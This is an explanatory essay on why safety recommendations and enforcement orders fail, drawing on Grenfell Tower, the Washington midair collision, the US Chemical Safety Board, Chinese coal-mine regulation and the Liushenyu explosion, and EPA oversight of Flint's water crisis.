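### Lakanal House and Grenfell Tower

On 3 July 2009 a fire at Lakanal House, a block of council flats in south London, killed six people. The inquests ended in March 2013, and the coroner, Frances Kirkham, wrote to several public bodies under an older rule that also gave recipients 56 days to reply. She asked the communities department to review Approved Document B, its guidance on fire safety in buildings, especially on how fire spreads over the outside of a building. She also asked it to encourage landlords to fit sprinklers in high-rise blocks.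 Her letter to the London Fire Brigade covered topics including training and the handling of emergency calls.

The Communities Secretary, Eric Pickles, replied in May 2013, within the time limit. He said that research was under way and that he expected a new edition of the guidance in 2016–17. The new edition had not appeared by 14 June 2017, when fire spread up the cladding of Grenfell Tower in west London and 72 people died.

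The final report of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, published in September 2024, found that in the four years in between, the department had not pursued the review with any urgency. Enthusiasm for deregulation had so dominated the department, the report found, that officials ignored or delayed even matters of life and death. The inquiry also criticised the London Fire Brigade for failing to learn from Lakanal House how to fight fires in high-rise buildings and handle calls from people trapped inside them.

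Judged by response rate, Lakanal House would count as a success, because the minister replied on time, did not refuse and gave a date. But that date was too late for Grenfell Tower. The refurbishment that added the cladding finished in 2016, so a new edition in 2016–17 would have come after the contractors had chosen and fitted the panels. To change that choice, the department would have had to revise the guidance by about 2014, and the firms would have had to follow it. The new text would also have had to clearly rule out those particular panels, which Kirkham had not asked for by name. Prompt action might therefore not have prevented the fire, but guidance promised for three or four years later had very little chance of doing so.

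The inquiry thought tracking such promises was part of the remedy. It recommended that the government keep a public record of recommendations by coroners, public inquiries and parliamentary select committees, and report to Parliament annually. The record would show what the government had done about each recommendation or why it had refused. The government agreed in February 2025 to publish a record of inquiry recommendations.

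INQUEST, a charity that supports bereaved families, has campaigned for something stronger, a "national oversight mechanism". This would be an independent public body that collects recommendations from inquests and inquiries and follows them up. In September 2024, a House of Lords committee proposed that a new parliamentary committee should follow up recommendations from public inquiries.

It seems worth having an independent body keep the record. If the government keeps it, the recipient of a recommendation describes its own progress. Between 2013 and 2017, the communities department could have written "accepted, review in progress" every year without saying anything false, while an independent body could have asked to see the draft.

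### Warnings before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 a US Army helicopter collided with a passenger jet approaching Reagan National Airport, near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. In March the NTSB reported that commercial aircraft and helicopters near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 of those cases they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. A helicopter at the highest altitude allowed on its route could pass only about 75 feet below a plane descending to one of the runways.

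Most of those 15,214 encounters were probably unremarkable, since a mile is not especially close near a busy airport, but the 85 are harder to excuse. The FAA already had access to such data and could have done the same count before anyone died. Much of this failure came at the finding stage of the chain, before the question of refusing the NTSB's advice arose.

Others had recommended changes, however. Witnesses at the NTSB's hearing in the summer of 2025 described a local working group on helicopter traffic that had asked for warnings on the helicopter charts and had not got them. When the NTSB determined the probable cause in January 2026, it cited the position of the helicopter route and the FAA's failure to review such routes regularly and to act on recommendations for reducing the risk of a collision near the airport.

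The 90-day duty to reply did not help the working group, because it applies only to NTSB recommendations. People who work beside a danger may see it years before a national investigator does, but nobody has to publish a reason for rejecting their recommendations. In March 2025, after the disaster, the NTSB urgently recommended closing the dangerous stretch of the route to helicopters while planes were using the affected runways, and the FAA agreed within days.

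### Should advice stay advice?

An overseer that can only advise can still criticise the officials who make the rules. In 2026 the CSB publicly warned that the administration's plan to weaken chemical safety rules would be "a significant step backwards", according to WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters* (2026). An agency that answered to the EPA might have had to get the statement approved first, but the CSB's statute bars any official from requiring the Board to submit its recommendations or reports for approval before they go to Congress.

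A related argument is that people speak more candidly to an overseer that can only advise. Claimants can't use the CSB's conclusions in a suit for damages, so a company has less reason to fight them or to stop its engineers from talking. If the Board could fine the company, those engineers would presumably bring lawyers. The protection is only partial, though, because a prosecutor or another regulator can still investigate the same accident.

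Another defence of advisory bodies is that they don't have to weigh costs. An investigator can state what would make a plant safe, and an elected or accountable official can then decide what the public should pay for. This fits the CSB fairly well, since Congress told it to propose steps to make chemical production "as safe and free from risk of injury as is possible". It fits the nuclear board less well, because the law quoted in *About Board Recommendations* requires that board to consider whether its measures are technically and economically feasible. In either case, the division of labour depends on the official weighing the costs openly.

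The clearest case against overseers that can only advise comes from Columbus, Ohio, where an explosion at a resin plant killed one worker in April 2021 and put eight others in hospital. The CSB sent the operator, Yenkin-Majestic, five recommendations in December 2023, and in February 2026 it wrote again to ask for an answer. On 1 September 2026 the company pleaded guilty to federal criminal charges over the explosion. The CSB wrote once more nine days later and again got no reply, according to Processing Magazine's *CSB renews call for safety action after fatal Ohio resin plant explosion*. The company may have made repairs without telling the Board. But the CSB's statute does not oblige companies to answer its recommendations, and the prosecution evidently did not lead Yenkin-Majestic to do so.

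With a company like that, the CSB can only try publicity. By the end of its 2025 financial year it had 101 safety videos online, with more than 70 million views in total. In a more recent video, it argues for equipment that lets workers shut off chemical flows from a distance, which three plants lacked when they burned in 2019. The Board's director of recommendations said that industry had not consistently followed existing guidance on such equipment, and called for regulations to require it where appropriate. So even this advisory body doesn't think advice is always enough, and wants a regulator to make some of its advice mandatory. That preserves its independence, but leaves the decision to the agencies whose delays it has complained about for two decades.

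An advisory body also depends on politicians for its members and money. The CSB had only two of its five members in September 2025, and it named uncertainty about continued funding as one of its main problems. The nuclear board needs three members for a quorum, and Congress has had to add a rule letting the chair carry on some of the board's functions when it lacks a quorum.

For fiscal year 2027 the White House again proposed to abolish the CSB, arguing that it duplicates the work of the EPA and OSHA. Their work does overlap, since several agencies may investigate the same plant after an accident, but they look for different things. Jordan Barab, a former OSHA official, told WTOP News that OSHA and the EPA mainly determine whether a company broke existing rules, while the CSB looks for causes that no rule covers, such as fatigue or poor maintenance. President Trump has tried to end the Board's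 funding since his first term, and Congress has refused each time, as Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board* reported. The latest proposal therefore cannot be explained simply as revenge for the Board's criticism in 2026.

A House committee was considering the latest proposal to cut the CSB's budget when a tank at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, imploded on 26 May 2026, killing 11 people. The CSB opened an investigation within a day. The proposal would have cut its budget from $14.4 million to about $8.2 million. In June the committee approved $14 million, according to KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026). The full House and the Senate still had to pass the funding, and the President had to sign it.

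## Why local authorities resist, and what has changed their conduct

Orders can go unenforced, just as recommendations can. In 2005 China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, ordered 5,001 dangerous coal mines to shut. By January 2006 only 2,157 had closed and the other 57% were still working, according to *Government Program to Shut Dangerous Coal Mines Proceeds Slowly, Results Mixed* (2006), a bulletin from the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China. Some probably shut later, since the count came only about five months after the central government called for unsafe mines to close immediately. But Beijing depended on provincial and local officials to inspect the mines, and many of them had reasons to go slowly.

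### When breaking the rule pays

Consider first a mine owner who cares only about money. Breaking a safety rule pays when

$$p \times q \times F < c,$$

where *p* is the chance that an inspector detects the breach, *q* the chance that a finding leads to a penalty, *F* the fine and *c* the cost of the repair.

Suppose the repair costs 2 million yuan, the fine is 10 million, and inspectors detect half of all breaches. If one finding in five leads to a penalty, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 million = 1 million yuan, and the owner saves money by leaving the danger in place. If half of the findings lead to a penalty, the expected penalty is 2.5 million yuan, and the repair is cheaper. The repair becomes the cheaper choice once *q*, the share of findings that lead to a penalty, exceeds 0.4.

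Overruling lowers *q*. When a mayor shelves an inspector's report, the rule and the fine stay the same on paper, but the owner has much less to fear. Raising the fine can compensate only up to a point. The fine would have to exceed 20 million yuan with *q* at 0.2 and 200 million with *q* at 0.02, and an official reluctant to impose a fine of 10 million is unlikely to be more willing to impose one of 200 million. More inspections don't solve the problem either, because with *q* at 0.2, even certain detection raises the expected penalty only to 2 million yuan, the cost of the repair.

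The condition leaves out what the owner loses if the mine explodes. If the chance of an explosion is *r* and the owner's loss is *L*, the breach is profitable when *pqF* + *rL* is less than *c*. The possible loss deters a breach only if the owner takes the risk seriously and would bear the loss.

A fine also deters only if the people who make the decision have to pay it. Owners who can pass their fines on to workers have little reason to care how large *F* is. At Listvyazhnaya, a Russian coal mine where an explosion killed 51 people in November 2021, the company kept a special fund for paying fines. About 600,000 roubles a month went into it from the workers' bonuses, according to AiF Kuzbass' *Прошло пять лет со дня взрыва на шахте «Листвяжная», унесшим 51 жизнь* (2026). The mine's former chief engineer said that some of the money was also spent on dealings with the supervisory bodies.

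### What enforcement costs local officials

The official who decides whether to enforce the rule makes a separate calculation. Shi and Xi (2016), in *Neighborhood Effects in Bureaucracy*, a working paper from Peking University, modelled it for the leaders of Chinese coal cities:

$$u = \alpha R + (1-\alpha)G.$$

Here *R* is the city's economic gain from coal, *G* is the political reward for a good safety record, and α is the weight the leader gives to the economic gain. Safer mining costs more, so *R* rises with the number of deaths the leader tolerates, while *G* falls. A leader who maximises *u* tolerates deaths until the economic gain from laxer enforcement no longer makes up for the damage to their career. The model assumes that the leader knows exactly how safety policy affects deaths, so another expert report would change the leader's decision only if it changed the economic gain or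 the career damage.

Much of the economic gain comes from tax revenue and jobs. *Race to Safety*, the later version of Shi and Xi's paper, reports that between 1978 and 1993 local governments could keep whatever public revenue was left after they had met their obligations to the central government. They also owned most of the township and village mines whose safety they supervised, much as Istanbul's councils had to enforce the waste rules against themselves. A government in that position pays for the mine's safety equipment and loses tax revenue if it closes the mine.

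The preference for output continued after those arrangements ended. After an explosion at a fireworks factory in Hunan killed nine people in June 2025, provincial investigators concluded that the local government had favoured output value and scale over safety. Some officials had ignored long-standing violations, according to *湖南烟花爆炸事故调查报告出炉 32公职人员被追责问责*, an article in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao.

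Some officials had their own money in the mines. In August 2005 the State Council, China's cabinet, ordered officials and managers of state companies to give up all financial interests in coal mines. By 1 November, 4,578 of them had withdrawn 473 million yuan, or about 103,000 yuan each, according to CECC's *Official Compliance with State Council Coal Mine Divestiture Order Is Mixed* (2005). A newspaper estimated in late October that more than 1,500 officials still held stakes, 922 of them in Shanxi, a northern province that depends heavily on coal. Only nine of the 27 provincial safety departments that reported results disclosed how many officials had sold their stakes.

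The order was also easy to evade. An inspection team in Shanxi found about 950 officials with 155 million yuan invested in coal mines, and 871 of them had to withdraw a total of 62 million. These figures come from two newspapers, but if they cover the same holdings, 92% of the officials gave up only 40% of the money. Some had transferred their shares to friends and relatives. Even a modest stake matters, because an official who secretly owns a tenth of a mine loses 200,000 yuan by ordering a 2 million yuan repair.

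An honest council may refuse to pay for a repair that mostly benefits people elsewhere. Suppose a repair costs 2 million yuan and prevents 5 million in harm, but only 30% of that harm would fall on the council's own residents. The council would be spending 2 million to save them 1.5 million, so it refuses, although the country would gain 3 million overall. Mining counties may face a similar problem, since many of the people at risk come from elsewhere. Several miners at Liushenyu, a Shanxi mine that exploded in May 2026, told reporters that they belonged to contractors' crews from outside the area. The contractors received a fixed sum per tonne or per metre dug, and the miners said the mine took no interest in their safety, according to a Xinhua state news agency investigation carried in HK01's *山西煤礦爆炸釀82死 調查揭「陰陽圖紙、通報人數不準」等黑幕* (2026).

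Promotion rules make delay more attractive. Chinese city leaders compete for higher posts, and their provincial superiors have long given most weight to economic growth. In one city in Guangdong in 2009, workplace safety and public order together made up only 10% of a leader's evaluation score. Growth also shows up in the current year's figures, whereas a neglected mine may not explode for years. If a mine has a 1% chance of exploding each year, an official who moves on after three years has about a 97% chance of seeing no explosion during that time.

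An owner can also bribe officials to lower *q*, which is worth doing if the bribe costs less than both the repair and the expected penalty. On 9 October 2026 a court in Shanxi sentenced two iron-mine owners, Pan Dangren and Wang Sudong, and 39 other people. Between 2006 and 2022, 48 serious accidents at the two owners' mines killed 54 people. The court found that Pan had given officials money and goods worth 8.6 million yuan and Wang 2.7 million, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *山西矿企瞒报事故致矿工死亡 涉案41人获刑*. It is plausible that the bribes kept the mines open, but the court didn't explain in its published summary what the officials did in return.

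Officials may also disagree about whose job it is to act, as Ümraniye and Istanbul did over the rubbish tip. After a gas outburst killed seven people at a coal mine in Yunnan in December 2025, investigators blamed weak local supervision as well as the company. They ordered written self-criticisms from the county and city energy bureaus, the county government and the county Communist Party committee, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *云南镇雄煤矿事故调查结果*.

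Several supervisors can provide less safety than one if each relaxes because the others are there. Suppose a supervisor who feels responsible has a 50% chance of acting on a danger. With three such supervisors acting independently, the chance that at least one acts is 87.5%. But if the presence of the others lowers each supervisor's chance to 20%, the combined chance is only about 49%, slightly worse than with one supervisor who feels responsible.

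### Why deaths fell after 2002

In 2000 the fatality rate in Chinese coal mines was 11 times Russia's, 15 times India's and 140 times that of the United States. The industry employed less than 4% of China's industrial workers but accounted for more than 45% of industrial deaths. Deaths peaked in the 1990s and were still very high at the start of the 2000s. Shi and Xi show, using official data up to 2011, that they fell quickly and steadily from 2003. The death rate also fell considerably, so lower output can't explain the whole decline. Progress was still slow compared with other countries, and 5,986 coal miners died in 2005.

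One explanation is that the central government took back control. Before 1999 the national coal ministry was weak, and the government repeatedly merged, abolished and rebuilt it. Local governments regulated small and medium-sized mines. Jia and Nie (2015), whose work Shi and Xi summarise, found that decentralising control of state-owned mining companies had made mines less safe, and attributed this to collusion between businesses and governments. A local government that controls a company can more easily agree with its managers to ignore a costly rule, and both benefit from the extra output.

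In 1999 the central government set up a national coal-safety regulator with its own chain of command. It reorganised the regulator in 2003 and raised it to ministerial rank in 2005. The government also began to punish officials for accidents. A 2002 law made them liable for negligence in workplace disasters, and 2005 rules set out sanctions for county and township officials and defined the responsibilities of provincial ones. Local governments had to report on safety every quarter. In 2008 the governor of Shanxi had to step down after a disaster that killed 277 people.

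These measures gave local officials a reason to act on findings they had ignored. Shi and Xi tested whether competition for promotion was part of why officials acted. They used 7,172 quarterly observations of coal-mine deaths, covering 163 cities in 20 provinces from 2001 to 2011. If officials compete with others in their province, a fall in deaths in neighbouring cities should put pressure on a city's leaders to improve their own record.

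To test this, they related each city's deaths to the average among the other coal cities in its province. They controlled for coal output, income, fixed differences between cities, and shocks that hit every city in the same quarter, and they allowed each province its own trend over time. Because cities influence each other, a simple regression would be biased, so they used a statistical method designed for mutual influence. As a check, they also used the other cities' deaths from the previous quarter.

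Deaths in a city rose and fell with deaths elsewhere in its province, but not with deaths in nearby cities across a provincial border, even within 250 kilometres. This is the strongest evidence for the promotion theory, because coal markets and mining techniques cross provincial borders, whereas competition for a provincial superior's approval doesn't. The relationship was stronger after the 2005 rules, as a national Party congress approached, and in cities with poor safety records. It was weaker where the city's leader came from the area, perhaps because local ties competed with the wish for promotion.

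The study is more convincing on how officials behaved than on how many lives competition saved. A correlation between neighbouring cities can't show how much of the national decline came from rivalry and how much from stricter inspection, better equipment or the closure of small mines. Rivalry can also weaken the pressure to improve safety, because if every city in a province is dangerous, none of them looks bad by comparison.

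The mine closures are hard to separate from competition among officials, because small mines were usually the least safe and closing them was one way to improve a ranking. In 2010, a safety official in Sichuan spoke of an "unfolding competition" after Shanxi had closed so many small mines that Sichuan was left with the most. The provincial safety bureau then set targets for every city in Sichuan.

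### How much of the fall was real

Officials whose careers depend on a death count can lower the recorded number by preventing deaths or by hiding them. Fisman and Wang (2016; also summarised by Shi and Xi) studied how "death ceilings", threshold numbers of deaths linked to promotion and punishment, distorted officials' incentives. With a ceiling of 20, for example, an official who has recorded 19 deaths has a strong reason to prevent or conceal the next two. An official who has recorded eight has little reason to worry about the ninth, and one who has recorded 25 has already missed the target.

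Shi and Xi looked for signs that false reporting had produced their results. They expected manipulation to be more common in the fourth quarter, when the annual evaluation ends, and in cities far from their provincial capital, which are harder to supervise. Neither test suggested that misreporting was the main cause of the link between neighbouring cities. But they said in the 2016 version that they were not trying to detect manipulation as such. The tests therefore support their theory about competition but do not show that the national death figures were accurate.

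Another study they cite found that provincial death rates in coal mining fell significantly before the "two sessions", the political meetings held each spring. The drop could mean that officials slowed production or inspected more carefully, or that deaths were hidden until the meetings were over. Concealment did happen in the wider mining industry. In the Shanxi iron-mine case, the court convicted seven people of failing to report accidents.

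Misreporting probably makes the improvement look larger than it was, but is unlikely to explain all of it. If the real number of deaths had stayed the same, officials would have had to hide a larger share every year to produce a steady fall in reported deaths. They would have had to do this even though the industry's accidents received more press coverage per death than other workplace accidents. Small accidents are much easier to hide than explosions that kill dozens, so the figures for large disasters are probably more reliable.

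### The Liushenyu explosion

On the evening of 22 May 2026, a gas explosion in the Liushenyu coal mine in Qinyuan County, Shanxi, killed 82 people, injured 128 and left two missing. The mine's owner, the privately controlled Tongzhou Group, had created it in its present form under a 2009 provincial plan to merge smaller mines. Its approved capacity was 1.2 million tons a year, which made it much larger than the village pits that earlier closures had targeted.

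Associated Press' *82 dead in China's worst coal mine disaster in years* (2026) reports that the National Mine Safety Administration, the current national regulator, put Liushenyu on a list of disaster-prone mines in April 2024 because of its high gas content. The listing didn't mean that anyone had told the mine to stop work. In January 2026 the province put the mine in category B, the second-best of four safety grades, defined as an average level of safety. The two assessments may be compatible, since a well-managed mine can operate in gassy rock, but the grade was unlikely to alarm anyone.

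Regulators had also penalised the mine at least five times in five years. Some of the violations were serious, such as a faulty emergency stop on equipment that carried miners, while others concerned workers without reflective clothing. In 2025 they fined it for a hidden workface, an area of illegal mining left off the official plans, but production continued.

In the deterrence condition, *q* was not the problem on that occasion, because the finding did lead to a penalty. Either the fine was too small or the company expected to avoid the next one. For a hidden workface, *c* is the profit the owner gives up by stopping, which may be far more than the price of a repair. The mine had also taken steps to lower *p*. According to HK01, it kept two sets of drawings and two monitoring systems, and disguised doors as rock walls with steel mesh and woven sacks sprayed with concrete. When inspectors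 arrived, someone at the entrance warned the workers inside, who closed the door and smeared it with coal dust.

The tax explanation does not fully account for Liushenyu either. The company left the coal from the hidden workface out of its output figures and paid no tax on it, so the county earned nothing directly from the illegal production. Officials may still have wanted to protect the legal part of the business and its jobs. They may also have taken bribes, or the company may have fooled them. It is harder to accept that they were fooled after the 2025 fine, because by then the regulators knew that the company had hidden a workface.

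Everyday supervision was also partly at fault. Regulators had stationed safety supervisors at the company, but the supervisors were ineffective. Survivors said that workers often ignored gas alarms and sometimes covered the sensors, according to Caixin's *Deadly Mine Blast Exposes Hidden Operations in China's Coal Sector* (2026). On the night of the explosion, the board at the entrance listed 124 people underground, but there were 247.

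A national campaign that began in 2023 had shut 510 hidden workfaces, Caixin reported. After the explosion, one Shanxi county offered up to 2 million yuan to anyone who reported another. Such rewards could make detection much more likely, since the miners know where the false doors are, but they won't help if officials ignore the reports.

Two days after the disaster, the central government published revised criteria for major coal-mine hazards, which took effect on 1 July. The 17 categories include mining when gas levels are too high and gassy mines without working drainage systems, according to Global Times' *State Council investigation team opens public reporting channels* (2026). Clearer criteria may help inspectors classify a danger. But Liushenyu is weak evidence that China lacked rules, because hidden workfaces were already illegal and the company had already paid a fine for one.

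### Investigating the investigators

The authorities began with local officials, placing three members of Qinyuan's emergency management bureau, including its director, under investigation in early June, according to Global Times' *Three local emergency management officials placed under investigation* (2026). Zhang's *In China's coal country, party chief called to account* reports that they also investigated the county's Party secretary, Zhao Yongjin, who had inspected the mine a few months before it exploded. On 10 June they announced an investigation of Zhang Heping, deputy head of the province's emergency management department, in connection with the blast, according to Xinhua's *Emergency official under investigation after fatal north China coal mine explosion* (2026).

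Investigators then turned to the national regulator's Shanxi bureau. By 20 July at least eight of its officials were under investigation, more than in any other part of the system, according to Yang Jieying's China News Service report, *塌方式”腐败！这个局局长、副局长、总工、处长、调研员全被查* (2026). Five worked in the eighth enforcement division, which supervised mines in the Changzhi area, including Liushenyu. The others were bureau director Hu Haijun, a deputy director and the chief engineer. Later that month a deputy head of the national regulator was also running the bureau, according to 許's *山西礦難後多官員落馬*.

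The cases against the bureau's leaders may not concern the explosion. The notices about the three leaders did not mention it, unlike those about the five divisional officials. Associated Press' *China investigates mine-safety official for corruption after deadly gas explosion* (2026) reports that Hu's notice referred only to suspected serious violations of discipline and law. He may have neglected the mine, taken money from someone unconnected to it, or done nothing wrong.

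Even so, the investigations give reason to doubt that central control ends local collusion. The central government had created a separate chain of command so that inspectors would not depend on the counties they inspected. But an inspector who answers to Beijing still works in the province, meets the same mine owners year after year and can take the same bribes. A central branch can also fail without corruption if it has too few staff or if they trust false drawings. Any law that lets a central agency take over from a local one may therefore bring no improvement.

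Punishing officials only after a disaster also lets others keep their posts after ignoring equally bad findings, as long as their mines don't explode. A penalty for leaving a serious finding unanswered would apply whether or not a mine exploded, and it would raise *q* before anyone died. It would also give officials a reason to discourage inspectors from recording serious findings, so someone else would have to check the inspections.

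The State Council's inquiry into the Shanxi coal mine explosion has a conflict of interest. It must establish the responsibilities of the company, the local authorities and the industry regulators. The Ministry of Emergency Management leads the team, which includes the National Mine Safety Administration, the Shanxi provincial government, the police ministry and the national trade union federation, according to Xinhua's *China's State Council sets up team to investigate Shanxi coal mine explosion* (2026). The mine safety administration and the provincial government have knowledge that the investigators need, but they also have an interest in where the blame falls.

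By late November 2026, six months after the explosion, the team had apparently not published its final report. The report on the much smaller Yunnan accident took more than nine months, and the one on the Hunan fireworks factory took nearly sixteen, so this delay is not unusual. Until the report appears, there is not enough public evidence to determine whether the national inspectors missed the hidden workings, found them and stayed silent, or reported them to someone who did nothing.

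## When a central agency can take over from a local one

China sent national inspectors into its coal mines, while the United States and the European Union leave most enforcement to their states but keep some powers in reserve. One such power, a takeover power, lets a central agency act in place of an authority that fails to enforce a rule. Central agencies rarely use this power, and often use it late. In Flint, Michigan, the EPA had enough evidence to intervene in June 2015 but did not issue an order until January 2016, while lead from old pipes was getting into the drinking water.

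### The powers a federal agency keeps

Under many US safety laws, a state can apply to enforce the federal rules itself. For drinking water, the EPA calls this "primacy". The state must adopt rules at least as strict as the federal ones, have procedures for enforcing them, and keep records. Michigan has had primacy since 1978, and by 2018 Wyoming was the only state without it. The state does the daily work with help from a federal grant, and the EPA oversees the state.

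If a state enforces the drinking-water rules badly, the EPA can do the following, listed roughly from the mildest step to the harshest:

1. It can demand information from the water system.
2. It can attach conditions to the state's grant or withhold the money.
3. It can replace the state's decision on how a system must control corrosion, for example if the state has abused its discretion in a case affecting many people.
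4. It can notify the state of a violation and, if the state has not taken appropriate action within 30 days, order the water system to comply or sue it.
5. It can issue an emergency order if contamination may present an "imminent and substantial endangerment" to health and state and local authorities have not acted to protect people.
6. It can withdraw primacy and run the programme itself.

Region 5, the EPA office responsible for Michigan, used only the first of these powers during the Flint crisis, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Management Weaknesses Delayed Response to Flint Water Crisis* (2018). EPA headquarters eventually used the fifth.

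### What the EPA knew about Flint

Until April 2014, Flint bought its water from Detroit, which added a chemical that coats pipes and limits corrosion. To save money, the city then began treating water from the Flint River until a new regional supply was ready. Its plant added nothing to control corrosion, so the river water stripped the coating from the pipes and lead leached into the supply of nearly 100,000 people. Eight days before the switch, the plant's water quality manager had told the state that distributing river water so soon would be against his direction.

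An emergency manager appointed by the state was running the city at the time, so the state was responsible for enforcing the water rules against a city that its own appointee controlled.

The main dispute was about when corrosion treatment had to start. The federal Lead and Copper Rule requires large water systems to control corrosion unless tests over two consecutive six-month periods show at most 5 parts per billion (ppb) of lead. Michigan's Department of Environmental Quality, the state regulator, told Flint to run the tests first. The EPA held that Flint was an existing system with a new water source and had to maintain treatment without a break.

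Even under the state's interpretation of the rules, Flint soon needed treatment. In the first round of tests, completed in December 2014, nine in ten sampled homes had lead levels at or below 6 ppb. That 6 ppb figure was already too high for the exemption, but the state asked for a second round, which gave 11 ppb. Both results could look reassuring because they were below 15 ppb, the "action level" at which a city must warn the public and start replacing lead pipes. A Region 5 scientist suspected that the true levels were higher because the city flushed taps before sampling them.

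The main exchanges in 2015 went as follows:

| Date | What the EPA learned or said | The state's position |
|---|---|---|
| 26–27 February | One home's tap water contained 104 ppb of lead; the EPA asked about corrosion control | Flint had an "optimized" programme |
| 24–25 April | Flint should have kept treating its water for corrosion | Flint had no such treatment, and the rule did not require it |
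| 1 May | | A study would be of little value, because Flint would soon change its source again |
| 24 June | A Region 5 scientist issued an interim report on high lead levels; at least four homes exceeded 15 ppb | |
| 21 July | The rule had required treatment since the switch | The state disputed this and asked for a legal opinion, but agreed to start treatment as soon as possible |

The state's false answer in February delayed the EPA by two months. In July the state also refused to stop the flushing before new state regulations came out. In August it wrote to Flint about starting treatment. The EPA Office of Inspector General described that letter as an order to optimise treatment within six months, but the EPA's *Emergency Administrative Order* described it as a recommendation. If it was a recommendation, the state was still only advising the city sixteen months after the switch.

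The legal question took even longer. Region 5 did not formally ask headquarters for an opinion until 30 September, and on 3 November headquarters issued a general memo supporting the region's reading. By then the state had admitted its mistake. As in Istanbul, a legal objection helped delay the work.

Outsiders moved faster. In August and September a private researcher found 43 homes with lead in their water above 15 ppb, including one above 1,000. A local doctor's study, released on 24 September, found that the number of children with elevated blood lead had risen by 90% since the switch. Flint went back to Detroit's water on 16 October. By then its pipes were so damaged that lead stayed above the action level until late 2016.

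### Why Region 5 held back

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Drinking Water Contamination in Flint, Michigan* (2016) concluded that Region 5 could have issued an emergency order as early as June 2015. The region thought it couldn't, because the state was already taking steps and the law allowed an order only where state and local authorities had not acted. But EPA guidance from 1991 told regions to go ahead if a state's action was too slow or too weak to protect people.

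The enforcement office at EPA headquarters recommended an order after the region first formally briefed it in September. The region declined to issue one. Headquarters could have acted without the region, because the EPA Administrator had kept the power to issue orders, but it continued to rely on the region's judgement until January.

Region 5 had some reasons for caution. In May an EPA expert had advised making corrosion control part of a long-term plan, because Flint's water had several problems at once. In July the state promised to start treatment. An order in June could not have got the pipes repaired quickly, but it could have required bottled water or another safe supply before the dispute about treatment was settled. The region could also have warned people in Flint without issuing an order. On 9 July the mayor held a press conference to assure residents that the water was safe.

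Region 5 also received 87 complaints about Flint's water before the emergency order, 30 of which mentioned lead. It answered with form letters telling people to contact the state or the city. Regional staff said that complaints about colour and smell are common and are weak evidence of lead. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain the response to the 30 complaints that mentioned lead. Sending people back to the authorities they were complaining about also defeated much of the purpose of having an overseer.

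### The emergency order and Michigan's reply

The EPA issued its order to the city, the state and the state regulator on 21 January 2016, 211 days after the interim report. Under this limited takeover, the EPA would test the water itself and publish the results, but Flint would still run its plant under state supervision.

The order gave its recipients one day to tell the EPA whether they intended to comply and ten days to answer every recommendation that an EPA task force had made since November. Flint had fifteen days to show that it had enough qualified staff, and it could not change its water source again until it had a plan showing that it could treat the new supply safely. The EPA noted that Flint had still not supplied information the task force had asked for in November, so the order also made it compulsory to reply to earlier advice.

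The Michigan Department of Environmental Quality (2016) replied the next day that it would carry out the measures, but complained of factual omissions and legal errors. It said the state had already committed tens of millions of dollars to filters, water, testing and medical services, and had met every recent EPA demand it knew of. It also questioned whether the EPA could order a state to do these things. Pollins (2016), the director of the EPA's water enforcement division, responded by telling all three recipients to begin work immediately.

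Michigan's letter did not spell out its legal argument, but the state had a serious one available. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't compel state officers to administer a federal programme. Parts of the Flint order came close to doing that, for example by making the state regulator responsible for checking that the city's plans complied with federal law. In the order's favour, the drinking-water law lists states among the "persons" it covers. Michigan agreed to comply, so the question was not tested. The constitutional limit helps explain why federal agencies often act directly against the operator instead of giving orders to the state.

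The order had lasted more than nine years when the EPA lifted it on 19 May 2025, after the city had met all of its requirements (EPA, 2025). The City of Flint's *EPA Lifts 2016 Emergency Order on Drinking Water* reports that the city had 13 fully certified plant operators by then and had signed a consent order with the state regulator in 2024. The takeover thus ended with the state back in charge of enforcement.

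An earlier repair would have been much cheaper. In January 2015 Detroit offered to reconnect Flint and waive a $4 million fee, but Flint refused. By September 2017 federal and state spending on the contamination had passed $400 million, not counting residents' claims for damages.

### Bringing a case after the state has brought its own

A federal agency may also bring its own case against a company that a state has already dealt with. Lawyers call this "overfiling". Two federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether the EPA can do it under the main US hazardous-waste law, the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act.

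Harmon Industries, which made railway safety equipment in Missouri, discovered in 1987 that its workers had been dumping used solvents behind the plant. It reported itself, cleaned up under state supervision and settled with the state without a fine. The EPA brought its own case and won a penalty of $586,716. In *Harmon Industries v. Browner* (1999), the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court for Missouri and six other states, overturned the penalty. It held that the EPA could act only if the state had not started enforcement, or if the EPA had withdrawn the state's authority to run its hazardous waste programme.

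Power Engineering, a metal-plating company in Denver, contaminated groundwater with chromium, disobeyed Colorado's clean-up order and refused to pay a state penalty of $1.13 million. The EPA had asked Colorado to demand financial assurances, which are guarantees that a company can pay for its obligations. When Colorado did not, the EPA sued, and a trial court ordered the company to provide about $2.1 million in assurances. The Tenth Circuit upheld the order in *United States of America v. Power Engineering Company* (2002) and rejected *Harmon*.

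Under the hazardous-waste law, an approved state carries out its programme "in lieu of the Federal program", and its actions have the "same force and effect" as the EPA's. The Eighth Circuit thought that running a programme and enforcing it were inseparable, so state enforcement replaced federal enforcement. The Tenth Circuit pointed out that the law treats the two separately and uses "in lieu of" only for running the programme. The section on federal enforcement requires the EPA to notify the state but does not require it to wait for the state to fail. Congress also expressly barred citizens from suing while a state or the EPA was diligently pursuing a case, but put no such limit on the EPA.

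The Tenth Circuit's reading seems closer to the statute's text. *Harmon* has a better argument from fairness, because a company that reports itself and settles needs to know that the settlement is final. If the EPA can reopen it, the state has less to offer companies that report themselves. But the *Harmon* rule also protects a company whose state settled for far too little, unless the EPA is ready to withdraw the state's authority. The Tenth Circuit called withdrawal "extreme" and "drastic", because the EPA would have to set up a federal programme to replace the state's.

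Nine states filed a brief supporting the EPA in *Power Engineering*, even though the case was about federal interference with states. One of them was Arkansas, which is bound by *Harmon*. A strict state can lose business to a lax neighbour, so it may want someone to restrain that neighbour.

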